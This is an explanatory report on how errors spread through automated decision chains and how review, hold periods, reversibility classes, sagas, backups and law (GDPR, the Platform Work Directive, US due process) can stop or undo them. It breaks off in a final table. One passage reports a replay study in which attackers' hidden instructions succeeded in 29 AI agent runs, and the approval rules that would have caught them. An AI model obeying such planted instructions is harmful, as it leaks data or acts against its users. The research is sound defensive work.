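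The Oversight Board has asked platforms to publish how many accounts they disable and under which rules. That would help, but the request doesn't cover appeals, reversals or how long people wait. Measuring the error rate would still require someone independent to re-examine a sample of cases, as with Uber's deactivations.

### What good review costs

Review works best when the reviewer can consult something the software didn't use or got wrong. In Allegheny County, that meant the call and the original records. For a banned user, it might be a written explanation or proof that their account was hijacked. The drawback is that staff read more private files and have to verify what people tell them, because a fraudster can also write a convincing explanation.

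Careful human review often costs less than the number of automated decisions suggests, because a company needs it only for the most harmful ones. Google disabled more than 270,000 accounts over child abuse material in 2021, or about 740 a day. Spending fifteen minutes on each would take 185 hours, roughly the daily work of 23 people. The work would be distressing, and fifteen minutes might be too short for a hard case, but a company of Google's size could afford it. Spending fifteen minutes on every flagged upload would cost far more.

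Reviewers also need the authority to disagree, and some will use it badly, as Green's evidence on judges shows. Allegheny County limited that risk by requiring a supervisor's approval to decline a mandatory investigation. Workers still declined about a third of these investigations, so their review was more than a formality. But the approval requirement may be part of the reason they accepted so many scores that were too high.

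Staff may also lose skill if they never decide a case without the software. Green points to experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm when they had to record a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion. Deciding first protects their independent judgement but takes up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

Timing involves a similar trade-off, because reviewing decisions before they can cause harm also delays the correct ones. This delay matters far more when a thief is using an account than when the next step is to delete the account.

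The easiest improvement is to follow up on what reviewers decide, which Discord failed to do. In Allegheny County, call workers were sending about 30% of the lowest-scoring cases for investigation. A supervisor who had compared the data behind the scores in a few dozen of those cases with the families' records would probably have found the zeros.

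## Which designs stop the error or undo its effects?

Nobody in Allegheny County noticed the zeros, although the county's records held the right numbers. A designer can have a system check its data against such records automatically. Other designs limit how far an error spreads, delay the most harmful step, or allow the damage to be undone. Most of these are ordinary engineering and would suit both Anna's personnel software, which follows written rules, and a team of AI agents.

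### Checking the input and labelling the flag

A loan officer would question an applicant who declared an absurd income. Caetano, Davis and colleagues (2022) note in *De-Risking Automated Decisions* that software does so only if someone has programmed the check. A test for absurd values is easy to add, but it wouldn't have helped Anna, because 2026 is a plausible year for a contract to end. Stopping a plausible error requires comparing the value with a source that doesn't contain the same mistake.

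Ruth Cole's bank could have compared addresses. Of the 476 people its program flagged, 80 were really on the list of people who had passed bad cheques. If addresses agree for 90% of the true matches and 2% of the false ones, requiring agreement leaves 72 correct flags and about eight wrong ones, which raises the share of correct flags from 17% to about 90%. However, the program would miss eight people who are on the list, and the bank would bear the cost of obtaining the addresses. The comparison would also be much weaker evidence if the bank and the seller of the list had bought their addresses from the same broker.

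The affected person is often the best independent source. Caetano and colleagues recommend "preemptive contestability", which means showing people the data and the preliminary decision before it becomes final, and giving them a simple way to point out mistakes. In their example, a camera system read the writing on a stranger's T-shirt as a motorist's number plate, and the motorist got a fine. The photos came with the fine, so the motorist could phone and have it cancelled before paying. This approach costs little, but showing people the data can help fraudsters learn what to fake. It also doesn't help people who never open the message, as happened in Michigan.

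If a doubtful match still gets through, the bank can send the reasons for doubt along with the flag. Ruth's bank sent only two words and a date, but it could have added the score of 0.83, the two birth dates, the name of the list and an expiry date. The card system might then block a card only above 0.95, and at lower scores send a message asking the customer to confirm her birth date. This prevents later systems from treating a weak match as a confirmed one. But more companies would hold Ruth's personal data, and the score is useless to software that has no rule for it. In Gong and colleagues' tests, AI agents sometimes adopted a wrong conclusion even when they had the right evidence, so the extra details may be most useful to whoever investigates later.

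### A milder first step and a shorter reach

The first action after a flag can limit the danger and still be easy to reverse. Ruth's card system could have blocked large purchases and left her standing orders alone. This reduces the harm that builds up before anyone discovers the error, but a real thief can still spend a little, and the restriction could leave Ruth without a hotel room if she is travelling. The restriction should also lapse on a fixed date unless someone renews it, so that a case nobody reviews doesn't stay restricted for good.

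The bank can also limit where the flag goes. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that when one AI agent hands a task to another, the second should get only the permissions that everyone before it in the chain also had. Authority can then shrink along the chain but never grow. Under a similar rule for flags, an unconfirmed match might entitle Ruth's own bank to ask her a question, but entitle another lender to nothing until a person had confirmed it.

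This would have kept Ruth from losing a car loan over one mistaken match, but it would also help a real fraudster at the next lender. Tallam tested the core of the design, but not the full system with working agents. The core applied the shrinking-authority rule correctly in every trial and took only microseconds per decision.

### How long to wait

The best length for a hold period depends on what an undiscovered error costs and what a day of delay costs.

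In an example with round numbers, a company flags 100 accounts a day for deletion, and 10 of the flags are wrong. Each wrong flag costs $2,000 if the deletion goes ahead. Each day of delay costs $5 for every one of the 90 correct flags, because those accounts go on doing some harm. Discovery takes 21 days on average, with the same constant daily chance as for Anna's mailbox. With a hold of *h* days, one day's flags therefore cost

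20,000 × exp(−*h*/21) + 450*h*

The first term is the expected loss from errors still undiscovered when the hold ends, and the second is the cost of delay (90 × 5 = $450 a day). One more day of waiting saves (20,000/21) × exp(−*h*/21) dollars, which starts at about $952 and shrinks. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the saving falls to $450, which happens when exp(−*h*/21) = 0.4725, or after about 16 days.

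| Hold period | Loss from wrong deletions | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| 7 days | $14,331 | $3,150 | $17,481 |
| 16 days | $9,336 | $7,200 | $16,536 |
| 30 days | $4,793 | $13,500 | $18,293 |
| 60 days | $1,149 | $27,000 | $28,149 |

A 60-day hold is worse than no hold. Even the best hold reduces the total by only 17%, and almost five of the ten wrong deletions still go ahead under it.

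If a temporary restriction stops flagged accounts from doing most of their harm, so that each day of delay costs $0.50 per correct flag instead of $5, the best hold rises to about 64 days and the total cost falls to about $3,800. Fewer than one in twenty of the wrong flags then lead to deletion.

But the restriction also burdens the ten people who did nothing wrong, and the $3,800 doesn't include their losses. If it costs each of them $20 a day until someone discovers the error, the best hold is about 59 days and the total is about $7,800. At roughly $66 a day, the restriction is no better than the plain 16-day hold. Many people would lose more than that from a day without pay. A company that counts only its own costs would choose the 64-day hold however harsh the restriction was.

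Faster discovery reduces the total cost more than a longer hold does. If a clear notice to the account holder cuts the average discovery time from 21 days to 5, the best hold without any restriction is about 11 days and the total cost is about $7,200, less than half the cost of the 16-day hold without the notice.

These results assume a constant chance of discovery. With the earlier mix of quick and slow errors (half taking 2 days on average to discover, half taking 40), the best hold is only about 6 days. By then almost all the quick errors have been discovered, and the harm from waiting longer outweighs the benefit of catching more of the slow ones. So a company needs to record how long its own errors take to discover before it can choose a sensible hold.

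### Where to put the person

A human checkpoint takes staff time and attention, so it matters which steps have one. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, warn that people who have to approve everything get tired and approve out of habit. They would require approval for changes that are serious and hard to reverse, when the system is very uncertain, or when the action affects someone other than the person who gave the instruction. Approval has to come before the action, since a reviewer can't stop a payment that has already gone out.

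To do this, a designer has to know which steps are hard to reverse. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, proposed five classes for the actions of AI agents in November 2026, each with a default rule:

| Class | Meaning | Default rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside changes | Act | Reading a contract's end date |
| R1, restorable | A full record of the old state exists, the agent can write it back itself, and no outsider has seen or used the new state | Act, then notify | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
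| R2, compensable | A further action reaches an acceptable state at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | Booking a ticket that has a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | Closing someone's login |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make up for the effect | Never act alone | Deleting the only copy of a mailbox |

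Closing Anna's login counts as R3 even though a technician can reopen it in seconds, because the class covers all changes to access. That seems right, since a lockout causes harm for as long as it lasts. Under these rules, the software that dismissed Ibrahim Diallo would have needed someone's approval before shutting off his access.

An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect, and an unknown action counts as R4. A company can lower some actions to R1 by first saving a copy of the old state. If the copy fails, the action returns to its original class. A saved copy doesn't help when the action discloses information, because people can't unlearn what they have read.

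The researchers classified 536 tools that AI models can use, such as programs for editing files or searching a database. Most only read information. Of the 203 that change something, they rated 115 as R4. These ratings are drafts made with AI assistance, and when Sufi rated 148 of the tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches, only 75 ratings matched the draft and 67 were stricter.

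The researchers also replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to see when a program using the classes would have stopped to ask. The program asks before any action classed R2 or above. Once the agent has read any data, the program also treats actions that could send information out, including opening most web pages, as R4. In 29 runs, an attacker's hidden instructions had worked and the researchers could link the attack to a particular action. The program would have asked before all 29 of these actions, while a rule of asking before every change would have covered only 18. The entire difference depends on counting the opening of a web page as a possible leak.

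However, the classes didn't reduce the number of questions people would have to answer. In 1,209 ordinary runs, the program would have asked 1,904 questions, nine more than under the simple rule. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a question. A looser rule that asked only about the most serious actions would have reduced the questions to 1,087, but it would have covered only nine of the 29 attacks. The replay can't show how people would have answered, or whether they would still have been reading carefully after a thousand questions.

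Showing people which steps they can undo may make them feel more in control. Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-State Governance*, built a prototype called TaskVM that labels an agent's actions as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. A separate program checks the screen afterwards, so nobody has to rely on the agent's own report that it has finished. In a study with 37 people, participants reported more control over recovery and more trust than with a chat interface. But the researchers kept the outcomes identical in both conditions, so the study measured only how people felt. More trust without better results could encourage automation bias.

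### Stopping a chain that is already running

Diallo later called for a stop button. It should be able to halt the process for just one person, since few managers would dare to halt a whole company's dismissals over one colleague.

A control can do more than turn a system on or off. Tallam lists six kinds of interruption: pausing, passing the case to a person, narrowing what the agent may do, changing the action, postponing it until some condition holds, and rolling it back. Diallo's director might have postponed the escort until someone had checked Diallo's contract. However, an employee who really has been dismissed could misuse such a control by persuading a friend to intervene.

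A faulty rule may produce so many actions that software can detect the surge, whereas a person has to notice a single error before it can be stopped. Caetano and colleagues point out that one member of staff who keeps making a mistake can affect only so many customers, while an automated system can affect all of them almost instantly. If about four contracts expire at Anna's company on a normal night, the personnel system could hold everything and call someone when the number passes 15. But contracts tend to end on the last day of a month, so the limit has to vary, or the alarm will sound every month until staff ignore it.

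This kind of halt is triggered by a change from the normal rate. Robodebt and Michigan's fraud software used faulty rules from the start, so they had no normal rate to compare with. For a new system, someone would have to estimate a plausible rate beforehand, for example by checking every case in a small trial. A surge may also be real, as when criminals hijack thousands of accounts at once, so it makes sense to halt only the deletions and let the system keep locking accounts.

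### Undoing the steps in reverse

Stopping a decision chain can leave a case half finished, for example with a customer's subscription refunded but their account still locked. Database researchers dealt with a similar problem decades ago. A database normally treats a group of changes as a single transaction, so that either all the changes take effect or none do, and it typically blocks other users from the affected data until the transaction finishes. This works badly if the transaction takes hours.

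Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed dividing such a transaction into a sequence of short ones, which they called a saga. Each step *T*ᵢ has a compensating transaction *C*ᵢ that offsets it. The system guarantees that it will run either the full sequence

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

or, if something goes wrong after step *j*, the sequence

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₂, *C*₁

The offsetting action reverses the original change without restoring the old data. If a customer cancels a seat on a flight, the program subtracts one from the current number of reservations. Restoring the number from before the booking would erase every reservation other people had made since.

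An account closure with four steps might look like this:

| Step | Offsetting action | What can go wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Lock the login | Unlock it | The owner may have missed something urgent |
| 2. Cancel the subscription and refund the rest | Restart it and collect the money again | The owner's card may have expired |
| 3. Tell partner companies that the account was closed for fraud | Send a correction | A partner may already have turned the owner away |
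| 4. Delete the files | None | The files are gone |

If a moderator cancels the closure after step 3, the system sends the correction, restarts the subscription and then unlocks the login. The login comes last because otherwise the owner might see that the subscription was gone and buy a second one.

The first difficulty is offsetting the fourth step. Garcia-Molina and Salem admit that some actions, such as firing a missile, may have no offset. For others they suggest an imperfect one, such as a second letter explaining that the first was a mistake. In case an offset fails, they recommend writing an alternative version in advance or having a programmer repair it, which they call inelegant but practical. A saga also lets other users see its partial results, so a partner company may act on the fraud message before the correction arrives.

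In a saga, the last step needs no offsetting action because the whole sequence has succeeded once it finishes, which is a good reason to put deletion last. The greater difficulty with wrongly closed accounts is that all four steps usually succeed, so no failure triggers the reverse sequence. The owner's complaint three weeks later has to trigger it, and the company must still have the offsetting actions ready then.

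Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply the idea to AI agents whose users change their minds halfway through a task. They prove that once an agent has taken a compensable step that conflicts with the new instructions, no planning method can avoid the cost of offsetting it, and that a conflicting irreversible step makes the new instructions impossible to satisfy in full. These results follow almost directly from their definitions. More usefully, they recommend giving tools an offsetting action, making steps reversible by default, and moving irreversible steps to the end. In simulated tasks, undoing work only as far back as the first conflict gave about the same quality as starting again, and wasted about a fifteenth as many steps. The tools were also simulated, so the tests did not show whether real services would agree to offset a step, for example by refunding a ticket.

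Undoing a step can also destroy what other people have done since. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, changed the file themselves, and then restored the copy saved before the agent's edit. In all eight cases, this erased the later work along with the agent's edit. A method that compared the versions kept the later work when it was in a different paragraph from the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, the method made no change and left the decision to a person. In another test, they removed a database table that the agent had created. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, but a row someone had added in the meantime was gone.

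These were small artificial files, but Anna's company would face the same problem. Restoring the whole personnel database from the night of 31 March would make her "active" again but lose a colleague's new address, so correcting only her date is safer.

### Sending the correction everywhere

To propagate corrections, the sender must give each flag its own number and keep a list of everyone who received it. The sender issues the correction under the same number, each recipient reverses its own step and confirms, and someone follows up with those who don't. The sender also has to keep a permanent record that the flag was wrong, or a weekly import may bring it back. Every recipient has to do some programming to support this, and the messages need protection against forgery because criminals have a motive to send false corrections that clear true fraud flags.

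The hardest records to correct are those that other systems derived from the flag, such as the missed rent payment in Ruth's credit file. AI agents with long-term memory create many such records because they turn stored facts into summaries and routines. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on this kind of memory. Of these, 127 deal with updating a stored fact, but the update rarely prompts a review of the summaries made from it. An agent that had noted that Anna was "a former employee" might keep that note after someone corrected her contract date.

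Only 27 of the 435 works, about 6%, offer any rollback. That figure includes restoring an earlier memory, offsetting a half-finished task, and undoing an effect in the outside world, such as a payment. Ding and colleagues found the last kind even rarer. They describe their collection as a map of the research, not a complete count, so the 6% doesn't show how many commercial products can undo their mistakes.

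A company can only pursue a flag if it has recorded where the flag went. Cobbe and colleagues set out what an organisation should record to make automated decisions reviewable. They borrow the approach from English administrative law, in which courts mostly ask whether the process was proper and not whether the result was right. Their framework has four stages:

| Stage | What to record | In Anna's case |
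|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | The system's purpose, risk assessments and contracts with suppliers | Who decided that an expired contract should delete a mailbox, and why |
| Model building | Where the data came from, design choices and tests | For a written rule, its versions and whether anyone tested it with a wrong date |
| Decision-making | Inputs, outputs, times, what staff did, and the actions that followed | The year 2026, the clerk's entry, and the systems that received "expired" |
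| Investigation | Audits, information released and any repairs | Her complaint and each system's confirmation that it reversed its step |

The records have to show what happened, because daily practice often differs from the manual. In a chain, the most important records are of the actions that each decision triggers. Without them, the personnel office could correct Anna's date and never learn that the mail server was still due to delete her mailbox on 15 April.

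Cobbe and colleagues want records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and understandable to whoever will review them. They don't recommend recording everything, because that takes enormous amounts of storage, exposes personal data, and can make the important entry hard to find. They also accept that one organisation's records may miss its interactions with other systems. Ruth's bank could show that it had sent the flag to the lenders' shared database, but perhaps not which lenders had read it there. Their paper proposes a framework, which they didn't test on a working system.

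### A copy the chain can't reach

If every earlier safeguard fails and the files are deleted, an independent backup can still restore them, as UniSuper's recovery showed. The company needs to keep the backup in a separate account with different passwords, preferably at another provider, so that a deletion or suspension doesn't affect both the original files and the backup.

The copy also has to last until someone discovers the error. If discovery takes 21 days on average, keeping the copy for 30 days would be long enough for 76% of errors, and keeping it for 90 days would be long enough for almost 99%. Vanished files are easy to notice, so the real figures may be higher. With such a copy, the company can delete the live files immediately instead of after a long hold.

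Keeping a backup copy takes storage, gives thieves another place to steal the data from, and lengthens the wait for people who want their data erased. Staff also have to practise restoring the copy, since Railway's customers couldn't reach their database backups during the outage. A backup restores only data. It could have given the father whom Google wrongly locked out his photos back, but it couldn't have undone the weeks he spent without his phone number.

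### What organisations have tried

Organisations already use several of these remedies, though they rarely publish results.

| Remedy | Use outside the laboratory | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Independent check of the input | HMRC restored its comparison with payroll records | How many wrong stops it now prevents |
| Source and uncertainty sent with the flag | None in the cases described so far | Whether recipients would use them |
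| Mild restriction first | YouTube pauses uploads on channels it thinks are hijacked | How many pauses are mistaken |
| Limit on the flag's reach | Google blocks only one service for some violations | How often the effects spread anyway |
| Hold period | HMRC gives families a month to reply | How many errors come to light in that month |
| Human checkpoint | Allegheny County's call workers | Whether workers elsewhere would do as well |
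| Stop control for one person's case | None in the cases described so far | Whether staff would use it in time |
| Halt when actions surge | Stock exchanges pause trading after sharp price moves | Whether it works for decisions about people |
| Correction propagation | US pension offices give people a letter to pass on themselves | How many copies stay wrong |
| Independent backup | UniSuper's recovery | How often such copies fail when needed |

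The human checkpoint has the best evidence, which comes from Allegheny County and mainly concerns scores that were too low. UniSuper's recovery is a single case. Sagas are an old idea in databases, but the versions for AI agents, such as the five reversibility classes and Tallam's stop controls, have so far had only laboratory tests.

Companies that sell AI agents don't publish much about these safeguards either. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical guides and governance frameworks. Forty of the documents made clear which tools an agent used, and 37 made clear how its actions were monitored. Only six made clear where a person or a rule could stop the agent, four described an independent check of its work, two explained how to recover from a mistake, and one explained how an affected person could challenge the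 result. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with a lot of technical detail, so typical ones may well contain less. But they counted only what the documents describe, and some developers probably have safeguards they haven't made public.

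## What does the law require before and after an automated decision?

Companies that sell AI agents publish almost nothing about how an affected person could challenge a result. The law requires many organisations to do more, but its duties apply at different points in the decision chain. Some laws require a warning before the harm occurs, or require a person to make the decision. Others let the affected person contest the decision or claim compensation afterwards, which may be too late for someone whose rent was due the week before.

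An invented case shows the difference. Marek delivers meals through an app and earns €600 a week. One night a data broker, a company that collects and sells information about people, merges his file with that of another man of the same name, whose insurer once rejected a claim as fraudulent. The broker's statistical model lowers Marek's reliability score from 82 to 41 and sends the new score to the app. The next morning (day 1), the app's software applies a written rule that closes every courier account with a score below 50. On day 4 the payment software skips closed accounts, so Marek doesn't get the €600 he has already earned. His rent is due on day 10. No person takes part in these steps, and the app never receives the insurance claim behind the score.

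### A warning before the harm

The strongest right to a warning comes from American constitutional law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), residents challenged how New York City stopped welfare payments. The city gave seven days' notice and accepted written objections, but offered a full hearing only after the money had stopped. The US Supreme Court held that this violated due process, because someone wrongly cut off would lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". An agency that wants to stop welfare payments must first give its reasons and let the recipient appear in person, question hostile witnesses and present evidence to an impartial official.

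Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the court declined to extend this to disability benefits. George Eldridge had been able to answer the agency in writing before it stopped his payments, and the court decided that this was enough. It weighed what the person stands to lose, the risk of error under the existing procedure and how much another safeguard would reduce it, and the burden that safeguard would place on the government. A hold period rests on a similar calculation. The majority noted that disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on financial need, and that Eldridge would get back pay if he won. A dissenting judge pointed out that the family had meanwhile lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and were all sleeping in one bed.

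Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* argues that automation weakens these protections even where they formally apply. A notice can't explain a decision if the software kept no record of its reasons, so she would require an audit trail of the facts and rules behind each one. Hearing officers tend to trust computers, so she would train them to expect errors and make them explain in detail why they relied on the output. She also criticises how courts weigh costs. Hiring an expert to examine a benefits system costs far too much to justify in a case about one person's food stamps, but the expert might find an error that affects thousands of people, and she wants courts to count that wider benefit.

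Citron also worries that programmers can change the law by accident. An agency that wants a new rule normally has to publish it and invite comments, but nobody does this when a programmer mistranslates an old rule into code. In Colorado, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the state's benefits system between 2004 and 2007. A hearing can correct one person's result but leave the incorrect rule in place, as happened in about 29 Robodebt cases before the Australian tribunal. Citron therefore also recommends testing the software and letting the public examine it.

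None of this would help Marek against a private app. The constitutional guarantee of due process restricts governments, and it applies to private companies only in unusual cases, such as when they take over a traditional government function. Otherwise, a person challenging a private company's decision has to rely on a statute.

One law that might apply is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law on companies that sell reports about people. An employer that plans to dismiss someone because of such a report must first give that person a copy. Marek would then see the other man's insurance claim while he still had his job. The Act doesn't say how long the employer must wait before the dismissal, though five business days is common. American courts have disagreed about whether this protection covers independent contractors, which is how most apps classify their couriers.

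Seattle has a clearer rule for app workers. Its deactivation ordinance generally requires a company to give 14 days' notice before closing an account, but the company doesn't have to wait in cases of serious misconduct such as assault or theft.

Under a 2019 European Union regulation, an online marketplace that plans to drop a business user, such as a small shop, must normally send the user its reasons 30 days in advance. The rule has exceptions, including one for repeated violations of the marketplace's terms.

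### A person who has to decide

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, covers decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the article as a general ban with exceptions. An organisation may make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the decision and have a human step in.

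When the law protects someone therefore depends on whether an exception applies. The ban should prevent an automated account closure, whereas the right to human intervention usually helps only after the account is closed.

In a chain, it may be unclear which company made the decision. A German bank refused someone a loan after receiving a low score from SCHUFA, a large credit bureau. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms, called the details a trade secret, and argued that the bank had made the decision. But the bank couldn't explain the score because it had never seen the calculation.

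In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed this gap by ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when entering into, carrying out or ending a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

The SCHUFA judgment places legal duties where a chain's error begins. When Anna phoned payroll about her missing wage, payroll could only tell her what her status was, and Marek would get a similar answer from the app. But the app closes every account with a score below 50 without considering anything else, so it clearly draws strongly on the broker's score. The broker then needs an exception of its own, and it has neither a contract with Marek nor his consent. Marek can take his questions to the company that holds the false insurance record.

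How far the judgment extends is less clear. It concerned a probability calculated from personal data, so a court might not apply it to a plain status such as Anna's "expired". An app that combined the score with customer ratings could argue that it relied little on the score. Article 22 also covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a limit that Green criticised because organisations can add a nominal reviewer. In 2023, Dutch judges treated Uber's decisions as automated despite its reviewers, but only after the drivers had sued.

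The EU's 2024 Platform Work Directive largely removes that limit for people who work through apps, including the self-employed. Under its Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The staff who oversee the software must have the training and authority to overrule it, and the platform may not dismiss or punish them for doing so.

On day 1, an employee would have to decide whether to close Marek's account. An employee who saw only the score of 41 would probably close it, but one who phoned him or asked the broker for the record behind the score would have a good chance of finding the mistake.

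A directive mostly works through national laws, and EU states had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. All but four missed the deadline, as Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. In *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, Haász (2026) listed the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had already met parts of the directive. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) had counted only three states, leaving out Lithuania, in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*. They estimated that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps.

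If Marek works in one of the other 23 countries, he generally can't enforce the directive against a private company until his country passes a law implementing it. He could try to sue the state for his losses, but he wouldn't get any money in time to pay the rent on day 10. The GDPR protects him in the meantime.

Britain has loosened its rules on automated decisions. It kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with rules that took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now let software make serious decisions alone on most legal grounds. Tighter limits apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell the person about the decision, let them respond to it and contest it, and offer human intervention.

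One improvement in the British Act is that it treats a decision as automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", so a supervisor with a "confirm all" button shouldn't count as a reviewer. But an organisation can provide all the safeguards after it has acted, so a courier in Leeds no longer has the ban on automated decisions that might have kept his account open. British courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but don't have to follow it.

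American law rarely requires a person to make the decision. In 2025 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying on software alone to discipline or dismiss workers. New York City requires bias audits when employers use automated tools for hiring or promotion, but not for dismissals. Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell employees when AI is used in decisions such as dismissals.

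California's privacy regulator has gone somewhat further. Its rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027, cover employment and contract work. A business will have to tell people before it uses a system that replaces human judgement, and in many cases let them opt out. It doesn't have to offer the opt-out if people can appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the result, so some people will still reach a human only after the decision has been made.

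### Finding the error and contesting it

People need to know the reasons for a decision before they can contest it. Under the Platform Work Directive, a platform must give a worker written reasons for closing their account no later than the day the closure takes effect, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. Unlike the protections in Article 22 of the GDPR, these duties also apply when software only supported a human decision.

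Under the GDPR, people can ask any organisation for a copy of their data and, if it makes automated decisions, for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained this phrase in February 2025, in a case about a customer who was refused a €10-a-month mobile phone contract because of an automated assessment by the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that Dun & Bradstreet must explain, in terms an ordinary person can follow, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, and that a formula isn't enough. If the company claims that something is a trade secret, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the customer may see.

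The court added that it may be enough to tell people how different data would have changed the result. Marek would see the error at once if he were told, "Without the rejected insurance claim, your score would be 82." But he might instead be told, "With two more years at your address, your score would be 55," which may be equally true but hides the error. Requesting the copy of his data is safer, because the copy should include the insurance claim he never made.

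He can then demand that the broker correct the record and stop using the disputed item while it checks. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, the broker must also tell every company that received the wrong data about the correction, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. But Article 19 doesn't oblige the app to reopen the account or send the missing €600. Other rules govern what each recipient must do after it learns of the correction.

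The deadlines also add up. An organisation normally has a month to answer each GDPR request, and can take two more months if the request is complex. If Marek waits a month for his data and another month for the correction, he will have lost about €5,100 before the right score reaches the app. American brokers covered by the Fair Credit Reporting Act normally have 30 days to investigate a dispute. If a broker deletes an item, the person can require it to notify employers who received the item in the past two years and anyone else who received it in the past six months.

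People who lose a social media account in the EU have separate rights under the Digital Services Act. The platform must give its reasons by the time the restriction starts, and disclose whether software detected the violation or made the decision. The user then has at least six months to complain free of charge. The platform can't use automation alone to decide the complaint, and qualified staff must supervise the decision. If the complaint fails, the user can go to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide, but the platform doesn't have to follow its decision. Small companies are exempt from the rules on complaints and outside dispute settlement.

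These rules address the failure that the Oversight Board described at Meta, where some appeals seemed to go through the same software again. They mostly apply after a platform has closed an account, although it must warn people before suspending them for frequently posting clearly illegal content. They probably wouldn't help Marek at all, because the duty to give reasons applies when a platform objects to something the user supplied, and his account closed because of something a broker supplied.

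### What may change in Brussels

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU rules on data. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the Commission's version of Article 22 would permit automated decisions under certain conditions, rather than prohibit them with exceptions. It would also let a company call automation necessary for a contract even if a person could make the same decision.

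Researchers at the European Trade Union Institute applied the proposal to four past workplace cases (Turki, 2026, *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*). They concluded that Uber would have had a stronger defence in Amsterdam, because it could have argued that its contracts with drivers required automated fraud detection. They also warned that companies could refuse a worker's request for data if the worker wanted it as evidence in an employment dispute. The institute belongs to the trade union movement, and a court might not have accepted Uber's argument. But Marek depends on a data request to find the insurance claim, so the change to data requests could harm him more than the change that would have helped Uber.

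National governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, want a milder version. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed that the Council's text no longer seemed to restructure Article 22. The Council's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), confirms that the draft keeps the prohibition. However, the draft loosens the contract exception through a recital, an explanatory passage that guides judges but isn't a rule in itself. An automated decision could count as necessary even if it could also be made without software.

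The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, focuses its wording on data requests on people who make them with an abusive intention, such as someone who offers to withdraw the request in return for a benefit. The organisation would have to show that it had reasonable grounds for refusing. Marek's request should be safe under that wording.

The Council settled its position in October 2026, but talks can't start until the European Parliament settles its own, according to White in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects Parliament to do so in February. In June, a joint draft from two parliamentary committees largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions that a civil liberties draft had proposed earlier that month, MLex reported in *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in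 EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). For now, Article 22 applies in its original form.

The Commission's package would also repeal the 2019 regulation that gives business users 30 days' notice. The Council would keep parts of it.

### Compensation afterwards

Anyone who suffers damage from a violation of the GDPR can claim compensation, including for distress. In a 2023 case against the Austrian postal service, the Court of Justice held that the damage doesn't have to reach a minimum level of seriousness, but the person must prove some damage beyond the violation itself. Marek could claim his lost earnings and perhaps the overdraft charges. Under the Platform Work Directive, a platform whose decision violated a worker's rights must correct it within two weeks, or offer compensation if it can't.

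In the United States, people may have to wait until an error in their records reaches someone else before they can sue for damages in federal court. The credit bureau TransUnion used to compare customers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals, without checking birth dates. A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report linked him to the list, and he sued on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts in their files. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that only 1,853 of them could claim damages in federal court, because TransUnion had not sent the others' reports to other companies.

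The other 6,332 had the same false label in their files, but the court held that a label nobody else had read did them no concrete harm. So under American federal law, Marek might have no claim for damages during the night when the broker's mistake was easiest to fix. He would have a claim once the score reached the app, a few hours before his account closed.

### Marek's rights in different places

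The table assumes that the facts are the same everywhere and that national laws follow the directive.

| Where Marek works | Before the account closes | After it closes | Is it in time? |
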